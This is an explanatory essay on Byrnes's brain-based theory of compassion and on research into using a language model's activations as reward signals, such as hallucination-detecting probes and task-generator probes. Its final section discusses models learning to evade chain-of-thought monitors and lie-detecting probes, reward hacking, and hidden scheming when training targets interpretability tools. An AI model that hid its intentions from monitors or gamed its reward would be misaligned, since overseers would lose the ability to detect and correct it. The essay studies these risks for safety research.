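What the predictor has learned can still change if innate circuits contradict it. Byrnes gives an example from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a teenager. A teacher had Burns stand on top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly felt fine, and was never afraid of ladders again. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit shut off the alarm because nothing was happening, and that the resulting error retrained the predictor. He admits this is speculative,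 but some mechanism of this kind is necessary because otherwise every false alarm would last for life.

A computer simulation supports the general idea. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) modelled a learner whose caregiver rewards it for good behaviour and then leaves. Her feedback trains an internal model of social reward, which supplies rewards once she has gone. This model kept agents from unlearning what she had taught them and helped them generalise to unfamiliar tasks. Agents that had only partly absorbed her standards did something like reward hacking against their own internal model. The simulation doesn't test whether brains contain such a model.

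One of Byrnes's readers raised a different worry. If the thought that a friend will suffer is unpleasant, the brain might unlearn whatever led to the thought, even the concept of the future. Byrnes answered that prediction, not reward, trains the brain's model of the world, so a person can't forget a piece of mathematics just because forgetting it would feel better. In his account, reward can influence which thoughts a person has but can't directly change the concepts that the predictor uses. A probe on a language model's current policy lacks this protection, since reward changes the weights that produce the activations the probe reads.

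### Controlling what the predictor learns

A predictor that learned from whatever a person happened to be thinking about would learn many false associations. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of the room. The alarm goes off while the person is still thinking about her, so the predictor would learn to raise the alarm at the thought of her. Byrnes's solution is that the innate spider detector also involuntarily turns the person's eyes and attention towards the spider, which interrupts the daydream before the predictor updates.

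Another reader objected that attention isn't that selective. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a basement, the person looks at the bike too, but people don't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepted that the person probably learns something about the bike. He thought the bike, the basement and the lighting each become weak evidence of danger, usually too weak to notice, and that later encounters with harmless bikes erase the effect. This is plausible, but it makes the attention mechanism harder to test, because the theory now allows for stray associations that nobody can feel.

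The steering subsystem could also control learning by setting η to zero at certain times. The predictor then still gives an output, but its connections don't change. Byrnes gives the example of filial imprinting. Baby geese learn to follow an object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is usually their mother but can be a boot or a box. He suggests that a crude innate detector labels anything roughly mother-like during those hours, and a predictor learns what the object looks like in detail. Learning then stops for good, and the predictor's output rewards the gosling for staying close.

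Byrnes thinks the learning rate in people goes up and down from moment to moment. One predictor takes its inputs from a person's concepts of bodily feelings and predicts their actual level of arousal. When people pay attention to their own bodies, the concept of feeling tense occurs together with real tension, so the predictor can learn which pattern of activity stands for tension. But someone reading about a furious character has the concept of rage in mind while feeling only mildly angry or not angry at all, and learning from such moments would weaken the connection. Byrnes therefore proposes that this predictor learns only while the person attends to their own bodily feelings. He compares it to a linear probe because it finds the correlation between a known signal and the unlabelled concepts that carry the same information.

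### From another person's pain to reward

This predictor learns only from its owner's feelings, but Byrnes thinks the brain also uses it to detect the feelings of others. According to the 2026 text of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, innate detectors of faces, voices and the way people move trigger a "social attention reflex", which briefly draws attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. Suppose somebody notices that Zoe looks stressed. For a fraction of a second, the observer's concepts of feelings no longer have to match the observer's own body and can fit the thought about Zoe instead, so the concept of stress becomes active. The predictor then responds as it would to the observer's own stress. A gate in the steering subsystem opens only during the reflex, so any signal that gets through it indicates what somebody else seems to be feeling.

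| Situation | What the concepts of feelings reflect | Does the predictor learn? | Does the gate open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to one's own racing heart | One's own body | Yes | No |
| Noticing that Zoe looks stressed | Zoe | No | Yes |

The predictor must not learn in the second situation, because Zoe is often stressed when the observer's own body is not. If the predictor updated at such moments, it would gradually learn to distinguish her stress from the observer's own and stop responding to her.

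Two further signals turn the result into compassion. One tracks whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and the other tracks how important the encounter feels. In a simplified form,

reward = friendliness × importance × apparent pleasure.

If Zoe is a friend (+1), the encounter matters somewhat (0.5) and she seems to be suffering (−0.8), the reward is −0.4, and the observer wants her to feel better. If she is an enemy (−1), the reward for the same suffering is +0.4. The theory explains spite as well as kindness, and it also explains why people want to be liked. The reflex responds strongly to eye contact, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about the person they are looking at. Much of the pleasure the circuit detects is therefore pleasure about the observer.

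The social attention reflex has its own predictor, so the thought of an absent friend can trigger it, just as news of a spider can trigger alarm. This is how Byrnes would explain his reluctance to destroy a planet of aliens he'll never meet. But the circuit responds only to what someone seems to be feeling, not directly to what they see or believe, because the steering subsystem has signals for pain and arousal but none for something like a saxophone.

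*Social drives 1* lists several ways people can evade the circuit. They can look away, stop thinking of the sufferer as a person, come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or convince themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these things partly because doing so relieves the discomfort, and he counts compassion fatigue as an example. The predictor doesn't have to change, because the person changes only the thoughts that reach it. But evidence limits what people can convince themselves of. Someone who knows that Sally is miserable can't simply decide to believe that she is happy, although motivated reasoning sometimes leads to that belief. Evasion is also harder because worry draws attention back to a suffering friend and because people like to think of themselves as compassionate.

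### What experiments have found

An essay in the magazine Asterisk collects much of the neuroscience that supports Byrnes's theory. Its writer is sympathetic to the theory and has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals. The evidence is strongest for the innate parts of the theory. The superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system in the mammalian midbrain, detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found hypothalamic neurons that help control when mice mate. These results show that innate circuits can detect other animals and produce social drives. Byrnes further claims that the detectors provide labels for predictors,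 which then recognise learned concepts.

Cell types provide less direct evidence. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the mouse hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types. We would expect this if evolution had built many specific rules into the steering subsystem and left the cortex to learn. But these regions also control breathing, temperature, hormones and many reflexes, which might require a variety of cells whether or not any of them decode learned concepts.

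The closest evidence for reward that depends on something learned comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate, so it performs without correcting itself. The findings show that a brain can compute a training signal by comparing behaviour with a learned memory, and can turn that signal off when it isn't useful. They don't show that the comparison uses a predictor trained on labels from an innate reaction. The songbird's signal also responds to a song the bird can hear, whereas the theory of compassion requires a signal that can respond to a thought about someone who isn't there.

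Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a brain region that learns associations. This fits the idea of many small predictors that learn side by side from different signals, and suggests that the arrangement may be very old. For mammals, Byrnes cites a 2023 study by Lischinsky and colleagues of two groups of amygdala cells that can be told apart in the embryo. The groups respond in very different circumstances and connect to different targets, as he would expect if genes assigned each predictor to its own reaction. Neither finding shows that a predictor's output can trigger the reaction it predicts, or that reward then follows.

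Experiments on helping are also inconclusive. Rats will choose the arm of a maze that benefits another rat, and they will free a trapped rat if they are friendly with it. Byrnes points out that neither result requires his compassion circuit. Rats may find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would not require a learned concept of the other rat's feelings.

### How much of the theory is established

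Byrnes is most confident about the foundations, calling the innate detectors, the short-term predictors and the two subsystems "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and learning rates, and about how the brain picks up other people's feelings. The compassion circuit is "much more new and speculative", and he expects it to be oversimplified at best. He often doesn't know where in the brain a component would be. The predictor of bodily feelings, for example, might be in the prefrontal cortex, the insula or several other places.

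Byrnes seems more confident in the predictors than the evidence warrants. He has acknowledged elsewhere that he has no conclusive proof of them, and he withdrew one supporting argument after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw convinced him that the findings had another explanation. Detailed criticism from neuroscientists is otherwise hard to find, perhaps only because few have examined the theory, which Byrnes has published mostly in online essays.

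Readers have questioned Byrnes's step from one's own feelings to someone else's. One argued that being happy is so unlike thinking "she's happy" that a predictor trained on the feeling shouldn't respond to the thought. This reader thought it more likely that the brain has innate responses to facial expressions. Byrnes replied that the two thoughts only have to overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. He also doubts that faces can be the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. His reply shows that the mechanism is possible, but introspection can't settle how much the two thoughts overlap in the brain, which is an empirical question.

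Byrnes suggests that researchers could look for the social attention reflex by finding an innate detector for other animals, such as a face detector, tracing its outputs, and studying each target in turn. A complete map of a mouse's brain connections would help. The Asterisk essay gives a less optimistic outlook for testing the wider theory without such a map, and predicts that the work will need very large mapping projects and more than a few years.

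### Building the mechanism into an AI

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes human social drives as using a rudimentary form of neural network interpretability, whose results feed into the reward. *Notes on technical alignment* considers how engineers could do the same in a future AI that learns as the brain does. The AI would need concepts of human emotions, labelled so that a reward function can use them. Engineers could copy the brain's method by giving the AI something like emotions of its own and training predictors on them. Or they could let the AI form concepts of emotion by watching people, perhaps on YouTube, and then find and label those concepts with interpretability tools. Byrnes currently leans towards the second approach, although he hasn't worked out when the labels should stop updating.

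This method would remove a central part of the biological mechanism by replacing labels that come from the learner's own reactions with labels that come from a programmer's interpretation of the network. Even if experiments confirmed everything Byrnes believes about compassion, they wouldn't show that a programmer's labels work equally well.

The AI would also have to think about people's feelings at the right moments. Byrnes sees no plausible alternative to copying the brain, using detectors for human faces and speech to direct the AI's attention. Existing machine learning methods can provide these detectors, but they might generalise badly, leaving the AI indifferent to some people or making it care about the welfare of teddy bears.

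Byrnes wants to copy some human drives into an AI, but not spite, and he worries about compassion too. An AI rewarded only when people seemed to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He hopes that a drive for approval, which in people develops into pride in being honest and respecting others' wishes, would prevent this. But that drive can also reward flattery and deception, and he doesn't yet know how to balance it with compassion.

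## The case for using a model's features as cheap supervision

The practical case for decoded rewards starts with the cost of checking answers and doesn't depend on what a future AI might want. A computer can run a program's tests or compare a sum with the known result at almost no cost, which is one reason reinforcement learning works so well in programming and mathematics. But a long answer about a historical figure can contain sixty factual claims, each of which someone has to look up. Prasad and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that a model's activations already contain much of the information such a check would provide, and that reading it there costs far less.

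### What a model represents but doesn't use

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently state invented facts, though their activations often show signs of uncertainty about those statements. Prasad and colleagues offer some guesses about why the answers don't express this uncertainty. The model may not reliably detect that the user wants facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking them was impractical. Or the parts of the network that assess a fact may be poorly connected to the parts that write the answer.

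Reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR) uses an expensive outside grader only to label the examples that train a probe. The probe then replaces the grader during reinforcement learning.

If the model already represents the concept, the probe should need few labels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some evidence for this. It fitted a linear probe to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to judge answers on a science dataset. The probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.805 with 100 training questions and 0.834 with 1,000. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises misses and false alarms, and weights every class equally. Replacing the linear layer with a small neural network raised the score to 0.840 at most.

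### Labels for five million claims

Prasad and colleagues tested RLFR on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Their prompts came from Longfact++, a collection of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography that call for long, factual answers. Gemma wrote four answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, then picked out every checkable claim and checked it twice using web search. A claim counted as undecided if the two verdicts differed. Of nearly 5 million claims, Gemini found 65.5 per cent supported and 22.9 per cent unsupported, and the rest stayed undecided. An average answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

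The researchers then gave Gemma a chance to repair its mistakes. They showed it each unsupported claim, told it that a grader had flagged the claim in a student's answer, and asked it to maintain the claim, retract it by admitting that it didn't know, or correct it with a specific replacement. Gemma maintained 39 per cent of the claims, corrected 48 per cent and retracted 13 per cent. Gemini graded the results, and judged that only 14.7 per cent of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69.4 per cent of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim.

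### Four probes

These labels trained four probes, two that find hallucinations and two that grade repairs.

| Probe | What it estimates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | 0.94 |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the actual error | 0.88 |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error without adding another | 0.88 |

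Prasad and colleagues also judged all four probes well calibrated, but they show this only as curves and give no summary figure.

These probes are much bigger than a single linear layer. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the other three use attention to weight the activations and have millions of weights each. Their size weakens the argument that a probe has to rely on concepts the model already represents, because a probe this large, trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, could learn to compute part of the answer itself.

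The classification probe's AUROC of 0.94 was measured on claims that Gemini had marked out. In actual use, the probe has to classify the spans that the localisation probe finds, using the trained model's activations. The researchers flagged a claim when the probe's output reached 0.7. At that threshold, 85 per cent of the flagged claims were unsupported, but the probes caught only 56 per cent of all unsupported claims, so the system cannot repair the rest.

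### From probe scores to reward

During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote answers and the first two probes flagged suspicious claims. The policy then made 32 attempts to repair each flagged claim, and training favoured the attempts that received a higher reward than the average of the 32. Each training step used 1,024 flagged claims, or 32,768 attempts. The researchers ran the reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma so that the policy couldn't learn to evade them.

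The reward depended on both the probe score and the frozen copy's judgement of each attempt's text. An illegible attempt received −0.2, and one that was vague or mentioned the grading set-up received 0. A correction that passed these checks received its probe score. Because retracting is easier than correcting, the researchers multiplied a retraction's score by 0.65. They also adjusted a further deduction during training to keep about 60 per cent of the repairs as corrections. Without that deduction, a retraction with a score of 0.9 receives 0.585, so the policy does better to attempt a correction only if it can expect a score above 0.585, and otherwise to admit that it doesn't know.

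### Where the 58 per cent comes from

Hallucinations fell by 58 per cent in the headline result, measured on 999 questions kept out of training. The researchers inserted repairs into the answers as the model wrote them. After claiming that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series titles, for example, the model added "actually, let me check that" and changed the number to seven. They also used best-of-32 sampling, in which the model wrote 32 candidate repairs, the system chose the most common of the three actions among them, and a reward probe picked the best candidate of that type.

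Averaged over the three training runs, the trained policy made 15.8 unsupported claims per answer without any repairs, 10 per cent fewer than untrained Gemma's 17.5. Inserting repairs lowered the number to 9.6, adding another 35 percentage points to the reduction, because after a repair the model no longer builds on the mistake and seems to become more careful in general. It also makes slightly fewer claims, about 59 per answer compared with 64, but the unsupported share still fell from 28 to 16 per cent.

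The last 12.5 points are the net gain from the repairs themselves. In each answer, the model repaired about 3.1 unsupported claims and spoiled about 0.9 true ones that the probes had wrongly flagged. Untrained Gemma maintained more than a third of such true claims, but the trained policy almost never did, because its training rewards good corrections and retractions but never maintaining a claim. One answer mentioned a sculptor called Moreau who refuses to finish a statue, apparently a character in an invented contract-law example. Partway through the answer, the trained model inserted a correction that no such sculptor is known.

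In about 3 per cent of answers, a bad repair disrupted everything that followed. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model wrote partway through its answer that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had just written. Prasad and colleagues expect a stronger model, trained with repairs already in its answers, to avoid this.

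### How much the reward training adds

The 58 per cent reduction combines the effects of training and of running probes while the model answers. The next table separates them. Each figure is the reduction in hallucinations as a percentage of the number untrained Gemma produces, and small differences in the totals come from rounding.

| System | Policy itself | In context | Direct repairs | Total |
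|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, repairs inserted | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
| Trained, repairs kept outside the answer | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained, repairs inserted | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| Trained, repairs inserted, best of 32 | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

With the monitoring probes and untrained Gemma's own clumsy repairs, the fall is already 31 per cent. Training adds about 26 percentage points and best-of-32 sampling adds little more than one, so the reward training accounts for a bit less than half of the headline figure. Without the probes, the trained model would show a fall of only 10 per cent.

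Training improved Gemma more than extra sampling did. With repairs kept outside the answer, the untrained model dealt properly with 17 per cent of the hallucinations that the probes caught. Using the reward probes to choose the best of 32 attempts raised this to 31 per cent, and choosing from 256 raised it only to 34 per cent. The trained model reached 52 per cent on its first attempt. About two thirds of its improvement came from better retractions, so it mainly learned to admit when it didn't know, though it also became better at supplying the right fact.

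As an alternative, Prasad and colleagues had Gemma rate its own 256 attempts in writing from 1 to 10, but the best-rated attempts succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. In an earlier version of the project, rewarding the policy with such ratings made it hallucinate more. They also tried fine-tuning Gemma directly on examples of corrections, which raised its rate of successful fixes by only 2 to 4 points.

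The researchers conclude that probes on Gemma's activations rank the attempts better than Gemma's written ratings do. That is probably true, but the comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of labels from Gemini, while the written ratings used none. Comparing the probes with an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels would be fairer, and could show whether the advantage comes from reading Gemma's activations or simply from having so many labels.

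### What it costs

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to reward the first 300 training steps would have cost at least $344,064, counting only web searches at 3.5 cents for each of 32,768 attempts per step. Their own reward system ran for 12.43 hours on 128 GPUs at $2.40 per GPU-hour, which comes to about $3,818, or about one-ninetieth of the Gemini estimate. In their summary of the work, they give a lower figure of roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps and don't explain the difference.

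Neither figure includes the cost of labels. Gemini graded about 660,000 repairs to train the two reward probes, which would cost about $23,000 at the same 3.5 cents each. Including this cost, a single run is about 13 times cheaper than using Gemini throughout. Checking the 5 million claims twice in batches of ten would cost roughly another $35,000, but developers need those labels for the monitoring probes whichever grader supplies the reward. The saving approaches a factor of 90 only if developers reuse the probes over many runs. Developers also pay for labels only once with an ordinary reward model, so low cost alone doesn't favour probes over it.

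### When the labelling model defines the truth

Gemini picked out the claims, classified which were true, and graded the repairs that trained the probes. It then evaluated the final result with the same prompts and tools. The probes therefore learned to predict Gemini's verdicts. If Gemini tends to mark true but obscure claims as unsupported, the probes will flag such claims, the policy will learn to withdraw them, and the evaluation will count every withdrawal as an improvement.

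The graded examples that Prasad and colleagues publish show how much depends on the grader's standards. In one, the model wrote that the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom's railway business in 2005. The correct year is 2019. The model then added that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and advised the reader to check. Gemini accepted this as a correct retraction, though the reader still doesn't learn the date and may conclude that no merger was ever blocked. In another, the model claimed that men reject unfair offers in bargaining experiments more often than women do, then replaced this with the claim that research doesn't suggest any such difference. Gemini graded the error as fixed, even though its notes describe the findings as mixed.

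Gemini searches the web, which makes it a better judge than a model working from memory. The researchers also checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini. The trained policy's scores on standard benchmarks, which don't rely on Gemini, stayed close to the original model's. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU's exam questions. These scores show that training did little general damage, but not that the long answers became more accurate. Most of the 58 per cent fall is probably real, but its exact size depends on Gemini's grading. Regrading the same answers with human experts or an unrelated model would be a simple test.

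### A task generator with an independent check

A later use of the same idea has a more objective test. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained one model, the generator, to write practice tasks for another, the solver. A solver learns little from tasks that it always or never solves, so they counted a mathematics or coding task as useful if the solver succeeded in one, two or three of eight attempts. Measuring this directly means running the solver many times on every new task. In software engineering, where the solver repairs a bug that the generator planted in a real program, one attempt can take tens of minutes.

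The PROPEL method runs the solver in advance on a single batch of tasks and trains a probe to predict which tasks are useful from the activations of a frozen copy of the generator. During reinforcement learning, an invalid task gets a fixed penalty and a valid one gets the probe's raw score. The final evaluation does not use the probe and instead runs the solver again on fresh tasks.

| Tasks and solver | Useful before training | Useful after training |
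|---|---|---|
| Coding puzzles, 3-billion-parameter solver | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Coding puzzles, 7-billion-parameter solver | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Bugs in unfamiliar programs, 27-billion-parameter solver | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The probes achieved this although they were only slightly better than guessing. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on useful and useless tasks, was between 0.59 and 0.66, where chance is 0.5. A weak probe can be enough because training that repeatedly favours the tasks it flags as useful can add up many small advantages. Suppose, for example, that 10 per cent of tasks are useful, and a probe flags 60 per cent of the useful ones and 40 per cent of the others. About 14 per cent of the flagged tasks are then useful, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. Wolf and colleagues also found that the spread of the scores predicted the gains from training better than accuracy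 did.

On coding puzzles with the smaller solver, the researchers also tried rewarding the generator based on live solver runs. This used 53,700 solver attempts, compared with 22,600 for the probe's training data, and raised the share of useful tasks only to 14.0 per cent. The probe may have done better than the live signal it imitates because eight attempts give a noisy yes or no, while the probe gives a graded score based on thousands of earlier results. The live version may also have needed more than its 30 training steps.

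The generator also learned to take a shortcut by repeating one topic, and after training about 74 per cent of its coding puzzles for the smaller solver were about sorting, up from 32 per cent. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced this to 69 per cent, but it also reduced the share of useful tasks to 17.3 per cent. For the larger solver, the same change cut the most common topic from 67 to 54 per cent of puzzles and the useful share from 12.6 to 9.8 per cent. The main results therefore show that the generator learned to write tasks of the right difficulty, but not that a solver would learn more from thousands of puzzles about sorting.

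### Expected reward inside the model

PROPEL's probe predicts how well another model will perform, but a model's activations also carry information about its own chances of success. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to estimate value, a reinforcement learning term that here means the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from its current point. They then removed most of the probe's inputs and found that less than 1 per cent of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction.

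Before the model starts its answer, these "value neurons" are only modestly predictive, with an average AUROC of 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. Asking the models how confident they were gave 0.52, so the activations contain information that the stated confidence lacks. But question length alone gave 0.62, so part of the neurons' predictive power may reflect that long questions tend to be hard. By the end of an answer, the neurons' AUROC is mostly above 0.8.

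The model also seems to use these neurons. Setting 1 per cent of one layer's neurons to zero, all of them value neurons, cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37.0 per cent, depending on the layer. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. Removing the value neurons hardly affected recall of simple facts. Xu and colleagues warn that the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and removing those could cause damage for unrelated reasons.

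A second small group of neurons tracks changes in value. Xu and colleagues call these "dopamine neurons", by analogy with the brain. If a reasoning step raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8, the change is +0.5; if the step is a mistake, the change is negative. They used a probe on these neurons' activations to choose among four possible next steps while a model solved mathematics problems. Average accuracy over three models was 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for choosing at random and 67.3 per cent for asking the model how likely each step was to be correct.

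These probes guided a search and didn't train anything. Using them as a reward would be riskier, because a model rewarded for expecting success might become overconfident instead of more accurate. It is safer to use expected reward as a baseline and compare it with the reward an answer actually receives during training. Errors in the probe then make training less efficient, but the reward still comes from outside the model. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) computes such a baseline with a linear probe on the policy's activations. On Qwen3-4B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the quantity it was estimating, and no larger probe had a higher correlation.

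Before 2025, researchers mostly used probes to study what models represent. Anthropic trained an extra output that predicted whether a model could answer a question, and Collin Burns and colleagues found a way to extract yes-or-no answers from activations without labels. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) trained probes to recover the feedback signal that fine-tuning had left in a model's activations, and compared it with the feedback the model actually received. Fel and colleagues cite four works on using internal features as rewards, one from 2022 and the others from 2025 and 2026.

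### Where features add less

Using a model's features for supervision saves the least when its outputs are already easy to check. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a half-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic, with a bug planted in the program that awarded the reward. Probes detected the resulting cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the text. The model learned only crude cheats, so the experiment can't show whether probes would help with subtle ones.

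Features might still help on tasks with checkable answers by showing which parts of an answer deserve credit. Another forum post, *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It rewarded some of these features token by token, in addition to the usual reward for a correct answer. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 64 to 83 per cent, while rewarding the same features once per answer reached 76 per cent. The advantage over whole-answer rewards is interesting, but the reward for correct answers could explain much of the rise from 64 per cent.

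A test on a simulated robot arm had a worse outcome. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* applied a sparse autoencoder to Octo-Base, the model controlling the arm. Some features tracked the stage of the task, and in a small pilot some correlated with success. The system then chose, from several possible movements, the ones that scored highest on these features. These movements scored well above randomly chosen ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

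## The case against training on the tools used to look inside a model

Developers can put a lie-detecting probe's score into the reward, or they can keep the probe out of training and use it to check the finished model. Many AI safety researchers think that training on the probe's score ruins the probe as a check, and they would rather keep the check than have the easy supervision.

### Fewer bad thoughts or better-hidden ones

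The best-known version of this objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", because training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

Yudkowsky grants that such training may do some good, but the detector can't show how much. Suppose a model lies in 100 of every 1,000 answers, and a detector catches 90 of the lies with no false alarms. A developer who knows this hit rate can divide 90 by 0.9 and correctly estimate 100 lies. The developer then penalises flagged answers until the detector flags only 9 per 1,000, and the same calculation now gives 10 lies. But of the 81 lies no longer flagged, perhaps only 30 became honest answers,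 while 51 became lies that the detector misses. With the 9 it still catches and the 10 it always missed, the model tells 70 lies, and the hit rate has fallen from 90 to 13 per cent. The detector would also flag 9 answers if all 81 had become honest and the model told only 19 lies.

A model can come to evade the detector without intending to. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Training for ability keeps producing new bad behaviours, training against the detector removes the ones it catches, and after many rounds the ones it misses remain.

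*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), by the forum writer williawa, accepts Yudkowsky's point but argues that some methods improve behaviour much faster than they damage the detector. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task and an accurate probe flags 16 as cheating. Nearly all the other 16 should be honest, so training mostly strengthens honesty.

This is a good argument about the first few updates, but the advantage may not last. Suppose there is one undetected cheat for every 15 honest attempts among those the probe doesn't flag. If undetected cheating receives slightly more reward than honesty, so that each update raises the ratio of cheats to honest attempts by 5 per cent, the two become equally common after about 56 updates. If honest attempts receive just as much reward, the ratio should not rise. The outcome therefore depends on how much reward honest attempts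 receive as well as on the probe's initial accuracy.

Williawa concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to subvert the probe, but thinks subverting it would be very hard. A person would likewise struggle to beat a brain scanner that was 99.9 per cent accurate and responded even to lies they were barely aware of telling.

### From written reasoning to activations

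The phrase "most forbidden technique" came out of a debate about training on the reasoning that language models write. Many models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought or CoT, before they answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, showed that a second model can catch cheating by reading this text, and warned that penalising what it finds can teach the first model to hide its intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), generalised the warning into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output.

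Mowshowitz worded the rule to cover every interpretability technique, although the paper that prompted it was about written reasoning. Other writers soon applied it to activations. For example, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses his label to describe training against probes.

Mowshowitz also objects to indirect pressure. He quotes a joke in which Frog puts a model's reasoning in a box that blocks gradients, and Toad points out that there is still selection pressure. Repairing faulty training tasks can also create indirect pressure, because if developers repair only the tasks where the monitor caught cheating, the model can still learn from the cheating that the monitor missed. OpenAI itself raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. Taken literally, a ban on indirect pressure would stop developers from acting on anything they learned from a monitor,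 which would leave little reason to have one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a weaker version of the rule for written reasoning, which is that developers should, all else equal, prefer not to train it to "look nice". Companies can break such a rule by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* describes.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that the case against training on probes is weaker than the case against training on a model's written reasoning, for two reasons. Developers can hold back probes that use other layers or other training data, and can fit new ones afterwards, whereas no monitor that reads the text will find scheming that has moved out of the written reasoning. People also can't read activations unaided, so a penalty based on a probe doesn't spoil anything that human readers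 relied on. The first reason is stronger, because the second doesn't help an auditor who planned to use probes.

### The comparison with a test set

Machine learning researchers normally keep some examples out of training and use them as a test set. A model can memorise the answers it trained on, so its score on those examples overstates its ability. Its test score is an unbiased estimate only if nothing in training depended on the test set.

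Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants interpretability to serve as the test set for alignment. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compares it to an MRI scan that a doctor repeats to see whether a treatment is working. He says developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on interpretability results. He also says they should avoid checking the same training run too often, because each change they make in response leaks a little information about the test into training.

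He expects this second kind of leak to be much slower. A pass-or-fail verdict on a model gives its developers at most one bit of information, whereas Prasad and colleagues' probes scored tens of thousands of attempts at every training step.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (MacDermott, 2026) uses a toy case to show how much it could matter whether a developer uses a test to filter models or to train them. In this case, 90 per cent of the developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and the test passes 90 per cent of aligned models but only 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, half of the remaining models are aligned. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, and the test is easy to evade, all 100 models pass and only 10 are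 aligned.

But discarding models is expensive. Only 18 in 100 pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs, on average, to get one that passes. Testing lets the developer reject a bad model but doesn't produce a good one. Yudkowsky similarly argues in the same list that discovering that a medium-strength AI plans to kill us wouldn't show us how to build a stronger one that doesn't.

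A commenter on williawa's essay worked out when training against the detector would be the better choice. Let p_c be the share of models that are misaligned and get caught, p_u the share that are misaligned and escape, and q_u the share that are misaligned and undetected after training against the detector. Training against it leaves fewer bad models in use if

q_u < p_u / (1 − p_c).

If every aligned model passes and MacDermott's other numbers are unchanged, p_c is 0.81 and p_u is 0.09, so the threshold is 0.09/0.19, or about 47 per cent. Williawa replied that this treats each model as wholly aligned or wholly misaligned, whereas a real model behaves well on some occasions and badly on others. The criticism is fair, but the formula still shows that the comparison should be with a developer who discards the models that fail, not with one who has no detector.

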